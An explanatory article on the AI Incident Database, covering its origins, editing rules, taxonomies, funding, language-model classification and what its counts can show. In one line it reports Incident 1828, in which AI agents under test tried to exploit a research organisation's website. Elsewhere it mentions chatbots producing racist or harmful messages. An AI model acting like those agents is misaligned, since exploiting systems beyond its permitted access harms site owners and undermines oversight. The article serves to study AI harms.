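# The AI Incident Database: voluntary tracking of AI harms and its limits

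## What is the AI Incident Database, and who runs it?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public archive of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Each event has a numbered record. Incident 1825, one of the newest in mid-November 2026, concerns a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan. On 9 November, the first day of a passenger trial, the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, moved left to avoid it and hit a roadside stone wall. No passengers or crew were injured, and the city suspended the service. The record is based on a notice in which the city said the cause was unknown and under investigation.

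A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the database, and people contribute everything in it voluntarily. No law requires the city or the maker of the bus to send the Collaborative anything, and the Collaborative has no power to demand the vehicle's logs or question the safety officer. If investigators establish why the bus hit the wall, the database will include their finding only if they publish it and somebody adds it.

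Anyone can submit an incident, and on the AI Incident Database's *About* page the Collaborative asks people to submit events even when they doubt that they qualify. Anyone can also search the records or download the whole set, and according to the AI Incident Database's *Contact and Follow* page, the code has an MIT licence, which lets others reuse it. The material comes largely from outsiders, above all journalists, writing about somebody else's system, so the reporting is mostly not "voluntary" in the narrower sense of pilots or engineers reporting their own mistakes in confidence.

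### The aviation and software models

Sean McGregor, the machine-learning researcher who founded the database, set out its design in a paper written for its launch, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020). He argued that AI developers kept repeating one another's mistakes because they had no shared record of what had gone wrong, and he looked to two fields that did have one.

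One precedent was commercial aviation. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and dangerous events, and adds its final report on each to the case record in a searchable database. Users can filter cases by aircraft, operator, weather, severity or phase of flight, or search the full narratives. Aviation also distinguishes an accident, which involves loss of life or substantial damage, from an incident, in which the risk of an accident rises sharply. A cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it counts as an accident if it burns them. The AIID uses "incident" for both. McGregor noted that deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, and partly credited this habit of self-examination.

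The other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, a public catalogue of software security flaws that held 141,076 entries when he wrote. Its main service is to give each flaw a number, so that everyone who deals with the flaw can be sure they mean the same one. Other people can also build systems that use these numbers, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which attaches severity ratings to them.

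McGregor took the shared number, which the AIID calls the incident ID, from the CVE list, and the filters and full-text search from aviation. Both improved on the existing lists of AI failures, which several people, including Catherine Olsson, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall, kept in online documents. Anyone looking for a particular problem in those lists had to page through the links.

He also followed the CVE practice of leaving interpretation to others, partly out of necessity. The database began as a project of the Partnership on AI, an organisation that technology companies fund and whose board combines corporate and non-profit members. In 2018 its members could not agree on whether to endorse a Google dataset meant to reduce bias in image recognition, because some of them doubted that anyone should improve computer vision of people at all. A body so divided was not going to issue verdicts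 on who caused what. So McGregor let different groups attach their own taxonomies, or sets of categories, to the same incidents. He even left the incidents untitled, since he expected corporate and non-profit participants to struggle to agree on titles. (They have titles now.)

McGregor could not copy the investigations behind aviation records, which rest on flight data and the findings of experts who had access to the wreckage. An AIID record rests on articles from the popular, trade and academic press and other public documents, which its editors call incident reports. To compensate, McGregor collected several reports per incident. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports in 2020, and he valued the range because people disagreed about how far technology or human error was to blame. But 18 articles can all rely on the same few facts. Journalists covering the Boeing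 crashes could at least draw on the work of official investigators, which is not available for most AI failures.

AI incidents also have no equivalent of "phase of flight". Every airliner takes off, cruises and lands, whereas an AI system may be translating a post or screening a job applicant, so no fixed form fits all the cases. McGregor addressed this with add-on taxonomies, which can be expanded as new kinds of failure appear.

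Another part of the aviation model is still missing. McGregor had expected companies and governments to gather and share their own incident data, with the database as one node among many, and the word "Collaborative" in the organisation's name reflected that hope. Eight years into the work, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) conceded that this had not happened in the way he wanted. He argues that companies understand their own failures best but have a legal reason not to record them, since a written account of a harm and its causes is what a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to obtain. Many firms therefore keep what he calls incident analogues, such as bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". Governments face a political difficulty, because publishing security flaws looks like a benefit to everyone,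 while collecting evidence of harm may increase the liabilities of powerful firms. This is a founder's diagnosis, and he offers no survey to support it, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

### Who was meant to use it

The 2020 paper describes four kinds of user, including product managers, engineers and researchers. A product manager planning a children's video recommender would find Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable content, and would write requirements to prevent a repeat. An engineer working on a self-driving car would find Incident 36, in which a woman in China was publicly shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus, and would add pictures of people to the safety tests. A researcher could study many failures together instead of one at a time. A search for "policing" at the time returned 14 distinct incidents, each with a number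 to cite.

McGregor's fullest example is a risk officer, whose job is to limit a firm's legal, financial and reputational exposure. Her company, a social network, is about to launch automatic translation. She searches for "translate" and gets 40 reports, including Incident 72, in which software translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them" and police arrested him. She learns that no available technique can rule out such an error, but that clearly labeling machine-translated text, for example, can reduce the damage.

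All four stories reflect the theory that developers who can look up past failures will avoid repeating them. McGregor closed the paper with George Santayana's line about those who cannot remember the past, and the AI Incident Database called the line the project's "change thesis" in a recruitment notice, *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022).

The theory depends on more conditions than the stories suggest. Someone has to think of searching before the launch, and the record has to include enough about why the system failed to suggest a remedy. The record of the translation case did, thanks to published analysis, but an engineer reading the Toyooka record as it stands would learn only that a bus swerved into a wall. Someone also has to care. McGregor thought a link to a past disaster would help a worried employee win the argument, because with harms on record "it becomes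 impossible to proceed in ignorance". That is plausible, but firms also release risky products for reasons other than ignorance, and aviation never relied only on remembering past accidents, since its regulators can also ground an aircraft.

Before publication, McGregor had already received requests to collaborate from large accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, research institutes and academics, but he named no AI developers among them.

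### From side project to non-profit

McGregor began collecting incidents in late 2018. He came to the Partnership on AI as a representative of one of its members, the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology prize competitions. Much of the first dataset came from people who already kept informal lists. In its launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI thanked Olsson, Hall and Pownall, along with Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and a group at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The database launched publicly in November 2020.

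In March 2022, after what the recruitment notice calls a fivefold expansion of funding, the project set up the Responsible AI Collaborative as its own organisation and began to hire. The team was complete by 12 July, when it held its first staff meeting, with people joining from California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam. *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (Schwartz, 2022) lists eight staff, including four engineers, a database editor, and McGregor, who combined editing with product work. The new money therefore went largely into software, and by December people could submit incidents in 133 languages and organisations involved in an incident could post a response to it (McGregor, 2022, *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments*).

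In February 2024 the Collaborative announced a partnership with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. Under the arrangement described in AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024), the institute takes over developing the code and the Collaborative remains steward of the data. The database's About page now shows all four engineers from the 2022 list under the institute's name.

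### Who governs it and who pays

The Collaborative's board has three voting members. Patrick Hall, who kept one of the early lists, teaches at the George Washington School of Business. Heather Frase heads the firm Veraitech and advises Virginia Tech's National Security Institute on testing AI. Kristian Hammond is a computer scientist at Northwestern University, where he founded a centre on machine-intelligence safety with money from Underwriters Laboratories. McGregor is executive director but has no vote; he sits on an honorary "emeritus" board. Daniel Atherton, who holds a doctorate in English, is lead editor, and he and McGregor are the only people with the title of incident editor.

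Some of the About page is out of date. It still describes Helen Toner, another emeritus member, as a director of OpenAI, though she left its board in November 2023. It also lists McGregor as a director at the Digital Safety Research Institute, an affiliation missing from the biography he published in June 2026. The list of the institute's staff may be out of date in other places.

Granted AI and Cause IQ both republish the Collaborative's tax records, but neither gives the database's yearly budget. Granted AI's *Responsible Ai Collaborative* lists total assets of one dollar, because the Collaborative reports its expenses through a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that handles money on a smaller project's behalf. Cause IQ lists no full-time employees, which may only reflect the same arrangement. The one large gift shown is $550,000 from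 the Waking Up Foundation in 2022. Granted AI lists it twice with identical details, which looks like a duplicate, though it could be two grants.

McGregor has said that funding is tight. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) reported that hosting costs spiked in December 2025, as traffic outgrew what the servers could handle for free. In November 2025 alone, users (and perhaps AI agents, he guessed) downloaded enough data to copy the complete database nearly 80,000 times. He does not think philanthropic grants suit routine maintenance. As of January 2026, he planned to seek sponsorship from the governance, risk and compliance industry, whose firms help companies manage legal and operational risk, beginning with a one-year trial led by one of them, Trustible.

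These are much the same sort of organisations that came forward in 2020. In return for their money, sponsors get early and guaranteed access to incident data and "direct input into the development of the database". The offer doesn't give them a say over which incidents the editors accept. Still, a firm that sells protection against AI failures has an interest in how the best-known list of those failures looks, and the Collaborative will have to keep that interest from influencing the list. The homepage was still asking for donations in November 2026.

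### How large it is

The database's size can be counted in reports or in incidents, and writers often confuse the two. A report is one source document, while an incident is one event, listed under one ID with all its reports attached. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2026 research paper, cites a tally from March of that year of 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents, or about four reports per incident.

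The archive held more than 1,000 reports at its launch in November 2020, according to Partnership on AI's *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*. The September 2024 figure of over 750, from Paeth, Atherton and colleagues' *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), is lower because it counts incidents rather than reports. By November 2025 there were more than 1,200 incidents, according to *The AI Incident Database* (2025), a Virginia Commonwealth University blog post. The highest number on the homepage in mid-November 2026 was Incident 1828, in which AI agents being tested by a safety firm tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI.

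The editors have been adding incident IDs faster. They added 101 from August to October 2025, going by the range given in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), then 148 from May to July 2026, up to Incident 1618, and about 210 more in the next three and a half months. Some of this increase may reflect a rise in harm, but editors assign an ID when they process an event, which can be years after it happened. Atherton (2026) explained in the May to July *AI Incident Roundup* that it included a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because reports of manipulated election videos had prompted him to work backwards through the local press.

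## How does a news story become a classified incident?

The database's two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, work from a manual they wrote. Its second version, the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, came out on 1 October 2026. In one of its example records, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with AI-generated legal errors in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings.

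### From submission to record

Anyone who reads about the motion can enter the article's web address, title, authors, publication date and full text in the submission form. The form can fetch the text automatically, but submitters should check it against the original and remove menus and advertisements without changing the wording. They also mark whether the article describes an incident or only an issue, which is a danger that has not yet produced a specific harmful event. The article is then only an incident report, and the editors still have to create the incident ID.

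Before creating an incident, editors check whether the database already has the event. They search the incident list, the pages for people and companies likely to be involved, the case name, alternate spellings and distinctive phrases. If the event is there, they add the article to the existing record. They do the same with news of a later sanction, apology or lawsuit; otherwise one bad court motion could become four or five incidents as the case went on.

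To count as an incident, a new event must meet five criteria: something specific happened, the editor can identify an AI system (even if not the exact model), the system helped cause the event, someone suffered harm or a credible near harm, and at least one source supports the essential facts. For example, a court motion containing errors qualifies because it has a filing date, an AI system produced the errors, and the court and the parties had to deal with them.

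Editors judge causation with a loose form of the lawyer's "but-for" test. They imagine the same situation without the AI system's action, output or omission, and judge whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way. If it would, the AI system is not implicated. The system need not be the only cause or even the main one. Voice-clone fraud meets the test, although fraud long predates AI, because the particular deception depended on the cloned voice. A leak of data collected for an AI project is outside the database's scope if ordinary bad access controls caused it.

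McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, described a case that was harder to classify. The database had received at least nine reports about Israeli forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but none of a known misidentification. The editors could have treated the surveillance itself as the harm. But Palestinians might argue that the guards would impose harms with or without the cameras, in which case the event could fail the but-for test. The reports stayed in the review queue, and such material could be classed as an AI issue instead. That category also covers research findings, such as that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software. McGregor and colleagues classed this finding as an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

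Once an event qualifies, an editor picks a main source. Editors prefer primary documents, such as court filings or regulators' notices, then independent journalism, then specialised or local coverage with unique facts, and finally first-hand social media posts. If sources are equally good, they choose the earliest one without a paywall. Atherton and McGregor caution that an institution's own documents can be "self-protective about responsibility", and they think the strongest records combine such documents with journalism.

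The editor then dates the incident by the filing, not the news coverage, and writes a description of about 500 characters. The editor lists Sullivan & Cromwell as a named party and adds a general tag, "law firms", so that users can find similar cases. If nobody has disclosed which AI tool the lawyers used, the editor must not guess its developer from, for example, the firm's client list.

Under the guide's governing principle, the database records public allegations without ruling on them, and editors word titles accordingly. They add "allegedly" or "reportedly" to claims in a pending lawsuit, and keep the qualifier if the parties settle without an admission. They use no qualifier for what an institution has admitted or a court has found, as in the model title, where the motion "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors". If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify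 or remove the record.

This rule is sensible for an organisation without investigative powers, but it means that an incident ID can refer to anything from a court's finding to a disputed complaint. Readers have to check the wording and the attached reports to know which.

### Near harms and private mistakes

If a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the victim from transferring money, the event counts as a near harm as long as the sources document both the deception and the intervention. It is also a near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard contained the problem.

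The distinction excludes routine cases of safety features working as intended, but it is less clear when the safeguard is a person. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include its human operators. A nurse whose job is to check an AI system's dosage advice, and who catches a dangerous dose, could therefore be either an outside rescuer or part of the system, and the guide gives no firm answer. The problem matters less for self-driving vehicles because editors ordinarily accept an unsafe manoeuvre as an incident in itself.

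Whether an invented legal citation counts as an incident depends on its consequences. If a lawyer spots it in a private draft, it is a product error, or at most an issue. If it reaches a court, as Sullivan & Cromwell's errors did, it becomes an incident, even though the software failed in the same way. The database can therefore show where such errors did damage, but not how often lawyers catch them.

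### Four recurring difficulties

In 2024, Paeth and colleagues looked for incidents that were hard to handle under the editing rules and found four recurring difficulties: timing, repetition, harm to society as a whole, and missing facts.

Paeth and colleagues use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as their main example of how hard it can be to date an incident. The scandal, Incident 101 in the AI Incident Database, involved a benefits system that falsely accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because an algorithm treated a second nationality as a risk factor. They could not establish when the faulty algorithm came into use. They also could not say when the harm ended, since some families went into severe debt and many children went into foster care. They noted, too, that the scandal could be entered as one record or as a separate record for each family.

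The AI Incident Database's Japanese page for Incident 101 (*インシデント 101*) gives the date as 1 September 2018, but one of the attached articles traces the false accusations back to 2013, and another describes a mother who received a repayment demand in 2012. Under Version 2, editors would normally use the date of the earliest documented harm. Two of the six attached articles are about a different system, the city of Rotterdam's welfare algorithm. The record also lists the developer as "unknown", a tag editors should avoid under Version 2. These problems don't cast doubt on the scandal itself, but they show how far an old record can lag behind the current rules, even for one of the best-known cases. Atherton and McGregor want broad clean-ups of old records to be planned projects rather than piecemeal edits.

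One AI system can fail in the same way many times, which makes incidents hard to count. Paeth and colleagues cite Incident 711, a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, where the reporting groups the crashes together and gives no way to tell them apart. Chatbots make the problem worse, since even a rare error can affect thousands of users. The database therefore uses variants, which are separate events that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. Editors list variants under the original incident and don't need an outside news report for them, which saves work. But Version 2 also lets editors create a full incident when grouping would hide an important difference in place, people or official response, so the number of incidents depends partly on their judgement.

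Some harms appear only across a whole population. Incident 348 concerns an allegation that YouTube recommended election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the 2020 US election. It is hard to identify one viewer whom the recommendations harmed, but Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database includes such cases. Version 2 looks stricter, because editors should file an issue rather than an incident when a source offers only a statistical disparity with no identifiable events behind it, so an editor applying that rule today might not admit Incident 348.

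Facts can also be missing, sometimes permanently. Journalists rarely know which version of a model was running or how many people it affected. The company may not know either, if it didn't log the inputs or someone destroyed the logs. The but-for test is also uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues note that aviation and cybersecurity investigators work with uncertainty too, and don't see it as a reason to give up.

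### How far is the work crowdsourced?

In July 2026 the AI Incident Database leaderboard credited Atherton with 902 new incidents, more than half of all the incident IDs that existed by then. Anonymous submitters had 156, and the next named person, Khoa Lam, a former data editor of the project, had 93. Atherton had also submitted 3,336 reports, compared with 934 from anonymous contributors and 417 from Lam. Other people do take part, and in 2024 Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 named submitters, but the public's role is closer to sending tips than to sharing the work equally.

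The database's capacity to add incidents is fragile because it relies on two editors. They have recently been adding about 60 incident IDs a month, and for each record they have to search for duplicates, check sources, write a summary and add tags. The site's About page credits groups at Georgetown and the University of California, Irvine, with collecting large numbers of incidents that have not yet been added. If Atherton stopped, the database would lose both its lead editor and its main finder of incidents.

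One person applying the same rules every day is probably more consistent than a crowd of volunteers would be, but his languages, interests and search habits also shape the collection. The guide's standard workflow has no step in which a second editor independently decides whether an event qualifies, so it is hard to know how often another careful editor would have chosen differently.

Software could do some of the work of matching new reports to existing incidents, which is an editor's job. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from an October 2024 copy of the database. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranked the incidents for each report by how close their numbers were to the report's. The right incident was among the top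 three for 98.2% of 475 test reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword search and 77.2% for the language model when it used only titles.

That would help an editor facing more than a thousand possible matches. But every test report belonged to an incident already in the data, so the program never had to recognise a new event, as editors must. The task may also have been easier than it looks, because editors write the incident summaries from the same reports that the program had to match. Russo and colleagues left a trial in the database's live workflow for future work.

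### Why there are several taxonomies

An incident ID records what happened, but comparing hundreds of incidents requires categories, and people want different ones. A policymaker may want to know who suffers and in which sectors, while an engineer wants to know what went wrong inside the system. The AI Incident Database still follows McGregor's plan of letting different groups supply their own taxonomies. It disclaims any "one canonical source of truth" in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, and its *List of taxonomies* leaves responsibility for each taxonomy with its contributors. Under its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), a new taxonomy should not substantially duplicate an existing one, promote a vendor's product or blame the parties involved.

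Incident 72, the arrest that followed Facebook's mistranslation of an Arabic "good morning", looks quite different under two taxonomies that people apply by hand. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built one around harm. Nikiforos Pittaras maintains the other, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), which covers technical causes.

CSET's annotators look for four elements: an AI system, an entity that experienced harm, a harm event or issue, and a direct link between that harm and the system's behaviour. The translation case seems to have all four. Annotators also separate tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which nobody can directly observe or which has no physical effect. A wrongful arrest is hard to place because it is observable but not obviously an injury or a loss. It fits better under CSET's intangible category of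 violations of civil liberties. Annotators should mark discrimination only on clear evidence, according to the field definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, so that label is doubtful here, and two careful people could easily fill in the form differently.

Pittaras and McGregor used this case as their worked example of GMF analysis in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. The analysis begins with the system's goal, here translation, which is clear from the news reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as gender bias in Google Translate, and combines them with expert knowledge to infer how the system worked and why it failed. In this case, the inferred methods were "neural network" and "distributional learning" (roughly, learning from which words tend to occur together). The suggested causes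 were "distributional bias" and "limited training data", which fit a press comment that Arabic's many dialects make it hard for machines to translate.

Annotators mark each GMF label as "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable, and attach the passage that supports it. "Neural network" would be known, because a report mentioned that Facebook had just switched to neural translation, while "limited training data" looks like a potential cause. When Pittaras and McGregor had covered about 12% of the database, the labels were split roughly evenly between known and potential, so a large share of what looks like technical data about AI failures is educated guesswork.

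Neither taxonomy covers most of the database. In 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with CSET classifications and 188 with GMF ones. CSET says it annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when it stopped. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page gave figures only for individual labels, the largest being 74 incidents with "visual object detection" as a known technology.

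The choice of definition also changes how many incidents count. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, the annotated set included 82 incidents in the information and communication sector, of which 59 met CSET's definition of AI harm. In education, 6 of 15 did.

CSET had two people classify each incident independently, followed by peer review. It also added simple questions about the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects, to focus annotators on the same details. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced disagreement but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* describes data on tangible harm as more consistent and less noisy because such harm is easier to observe.

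### Classification by language model

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project that catalogues risks from AI, runs an AI Incident Tracker that uses large language models instead of human annotators. From the database's reports, a model classifies each incident by type of risk, cause, severity of harm and risk level under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. This gives much wider coverage, and in July 2026 the category counts on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page added up to 988 incidents. The label on the Dutch scandal is "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", with a note that no person has corrected it.

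The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the team's pilot test of the method. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, using only the raw reports and the instructions given to the models. The sample had one incident from each of MIT's seven risk domains and an extra one from each of the three most common. The reviewers then settled their differences, and the team compared eight models' classifications with the agreed answers.

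The team measured agreement on scaled ratings with quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The agreement between the two humans was 0.31 on severity of harm, which conventionally counts as only "fair", and 0.56, or "moderate", on the EU risk level.

With the original instructions, several models matched or beat the human level on severity, cause and broad type of risk. The stronger models fell slightly short on the 24 narrower subtypes, by a margin too small to mean much with 10 incidents. The models did much worse on the EU risk level, where four of the eight agreed with the human answers less than chance would predict. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the errors and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched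 or exceeded the human level on every taxonomy. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average.

The result is encouraging for cost and coverage, but matching the humans is a low standard when their agreement with each other is only 0.31. The comparison probably also favours the models, because the team scored the humans against each other but scored the models against an agreed answer, after discussion had removed some individual mistakes. The team also refined the instructions on the same 10 incidents it used for the final test.

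The weakness on EU risk levels matters because the tracker publishes them. Earlier results from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 3% of reported incidents in the prohibited category and 35% in the high-risk one. These figures look more reliable than the pilot suggests they are. The team plans a larger study that will hold back some human-reviewed incidents as a check, and intends to reclassify the whole database with the improved model and instructions.

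## What has the data been used for, and what can its counts show?

Most documented users of these records are researchers, rather than the product managers and engineers McGregor had in mind. They have studied how AI systems come to cause harm, how companies respond, and whether those companies had warned their investors.

### How AI causes harm

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, started with the roughly 200 incidents that CSET had annotated. She traced how each system's deployment led to harm and sorted the recurring patterns into six mechanisms. Three are intentional. Developers may design a system to do harm, as with apps that make fake nude images. Users may misuse an ordinary product, as when members of the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' voice software to make hateful recordings in celebrities' voices. Attackers may also interfere with a system.

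The unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but fits its setting poorly. Starbucks, for example, used software to match shifts to predicted customer traffic, and its employees got unstable hours at short notice.

CSET had not chosen its incidents at random, so Hoffmann tested the six mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200. In 48, she could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one, because too little was known about the system.

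The list is a sound use of the data, since one well-documented case is enough to show that a mechanism exists. Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, but the records alone are not enough to establish this. Her many examples of harm from single-purpose systems prove that such systems can be dangerous, but to compare them with more capable ones, she would have to know how much people use each kind.

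Hoffmann, writing for policymakers, suggests that developers could use the six mechanisms for the risk modelling in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This proposal doesn't show that any official decision has relied on the database.

### How companies respond

Companies can post a response to an incident, which was meant to supply the technical detail that news stories lack. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined these responses. In March 2025 the database had 962 incidents, 48 of which had reports that editors had tagged as responses. Of these 163 reports, only five were official statements from a company that had built or deployed the system. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release. None of the five had enough technical detail to help other developers, and apparently no company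 had submitted one itself.

The other tagged reports were comments that companies gave to journalists or regulators, and reactions from victims, parents and lawmakers. Richards and colleagues used them to study accountability instead. Incidents in which one organisation both built and ran the system made up 45% of the database but 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Richards and colleagues concluded that having an identifiable company to blame does not make a response more likely.

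The tags are weak evidence here. An unknown developer cannot issue an official statement, so in those cases editors must have been tagging other people's reactions. The individual histories are better evidence. In 2023, fake nude images of female students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, and the attached reports cover the parents' letters, the police investigation and the reintroduction of a bill in Congress. Researchers can learn a good deal from that record about how communities react to a new kind of abuse, even without knowing how typical the case is.

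### What companies tell investors

US securities rules require listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these disclosures cover the harms that companies' AI systems later cause. They combined incidents from the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and a news monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, into a set of 9,001. They then used language models to sort these incidents, and the AI risks described in the filings of 328 companies, into the same 24 types.

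Company filings from both before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents. In half of these, the company disclosed the relevant type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Two incidents from November 2024 involved Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its filings covered the type of risk in one, where Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not in the other, where changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Overall, companies disclosed the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

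The figure of one half depends heavily on which incidents are in the sample. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and private firms such as OpenAI are missing. The undisclosed share also changed over time, falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. It also depends on how closely a disclosure has to match. When Allmendinger and colleagues used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share was 42%.

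The contrast between kinds of harm is more reliable because it also appears within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and for none of its harms to society. Heavy press coverage of Alphabet would not produce that gap by itself. The gap also doesn't mean that Alphabet broke the law, because a harm to the public may pose no financial risk to the company.

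### Has the database prevented a repeated failure?

No published study appears to show a developer looking up a past incident and avoiding a repeat. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied the database's intended users in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models, surveyed 86 practitioners, and compared their concerns with 874 incidents from the database. The researchers supplied the incidents, so the comparison doesn't show that developers consult them.

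These results also cast some doubt on McGregor's theory that a shared memory of failures would prevent new ones. The developers generally knew what could go wrong but often did too little about it early on, when preparing a project and choosing a model. They mainly complained that they lacked concrete guidance, which a longer list of failures would not provide.

Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its original aim, because press reports rarely give engineers enough detail. They cite some narrower technical studies that used the records, and a classroom trial by Michael Feffer, Nikolas Martelaro and Hoda Heidari in which the database improved machine-learning students' understanding of AI harms and their sense of urgency. The trial is evidence that the database can change attitudes, but not that it prevents incidents. Prevention is hard to observe, since failures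 that never happened leave no record and companies have little reason to publicise near misses. Still, six years after the launch, one would hope for at least a few documented examples of it.

### Do rising counts mean rising harm?

The general public mostly encounters the database through its rising incident count. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a TIME article (Booth, 2026), reported that incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Hoffmann sees the rise as a sign that efforts to prevent harm may be falling short. Atherton told Booth that it partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

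Atherton's point is one part of a more general problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, which McGregor co-wrote, point out that a raw count mixes three things. If each harm gets at most one record, the relation is:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that someone records a harm

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of conversations with a chatbot or miles driven by a car. In the following invented example, people use a chatbot twice as much in the second year as in the first, and each harm is 1.5 times as likely to reach the database.

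| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harms per 10,000 conversations | 1 | 1 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of recording each harm | 2% | 3% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 |

The count triples although the chatbot is no more dangerous to use. Twice as many people were hurt, so harm has risen, but a reader of the database would overestimate the increase and might blame the wrong cause. The count can also understate an increase in harm. If the chatbot became twice as dangerous while journalists lost interest and covered half as large a share of cases, the count would stay the same.

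In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to account for exposure. Trout works for an AI insurance company, and McGregor is again a co-author. They found that AIID incidents involving generative AI and the most advanced models roughly doubled from 2023 to 2025. Business spending on access to such models grew 25-fold over the same period, so incidents per dollar fell by about 91%. A broader index, which added lawsuits and companies' own moderation figures and compared them with several measures of usage, fell by more than 80%.

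This is some evidence that AI has become more reliable per use, but it rests on three yearly data points, and business spending is a poor measure of exposure when most incidents involve consumers. The ratio also depends on how likely an incident is to be recorded. If the press covers a smaller share of failures as AI becomes routine, the ratio falls even if the systems are no safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater public attention.

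### Which harms never reach the database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm has to pass: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and scope. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

An applicant first has to notice that something is wrong, which is difficult when all she sees is a refusal. She then has to trace the refusal to an AI system rather than to her own finances. Someone must keep a record, and it must reach a person willing to report it. A contributor to the database then has to come across the report. Finally, the case has to fit the definition of an incident, which a statistical disparity alone does not.

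The losses compound from stage to stage. If half of the harms reaching each of the six stages passed it (another invented figure), one in 64 would enter the database. The real odds differ greatly by type of harm. A shocking answer from an American chatbot that goes viral can pass all six stages within days, and so can a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. Bias cases that reach a court have a moderate chance. Slow, widely spread harms mostly drop out, especially when they affect poor or remote communities.

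Richards and colleagues found that the attached articles were almost exclusively in English, and they note that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press are submitted to the database. They also warn that the seven incidents concerning police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, may reflect the efforts of a few database editors, who submitted many of the reports.

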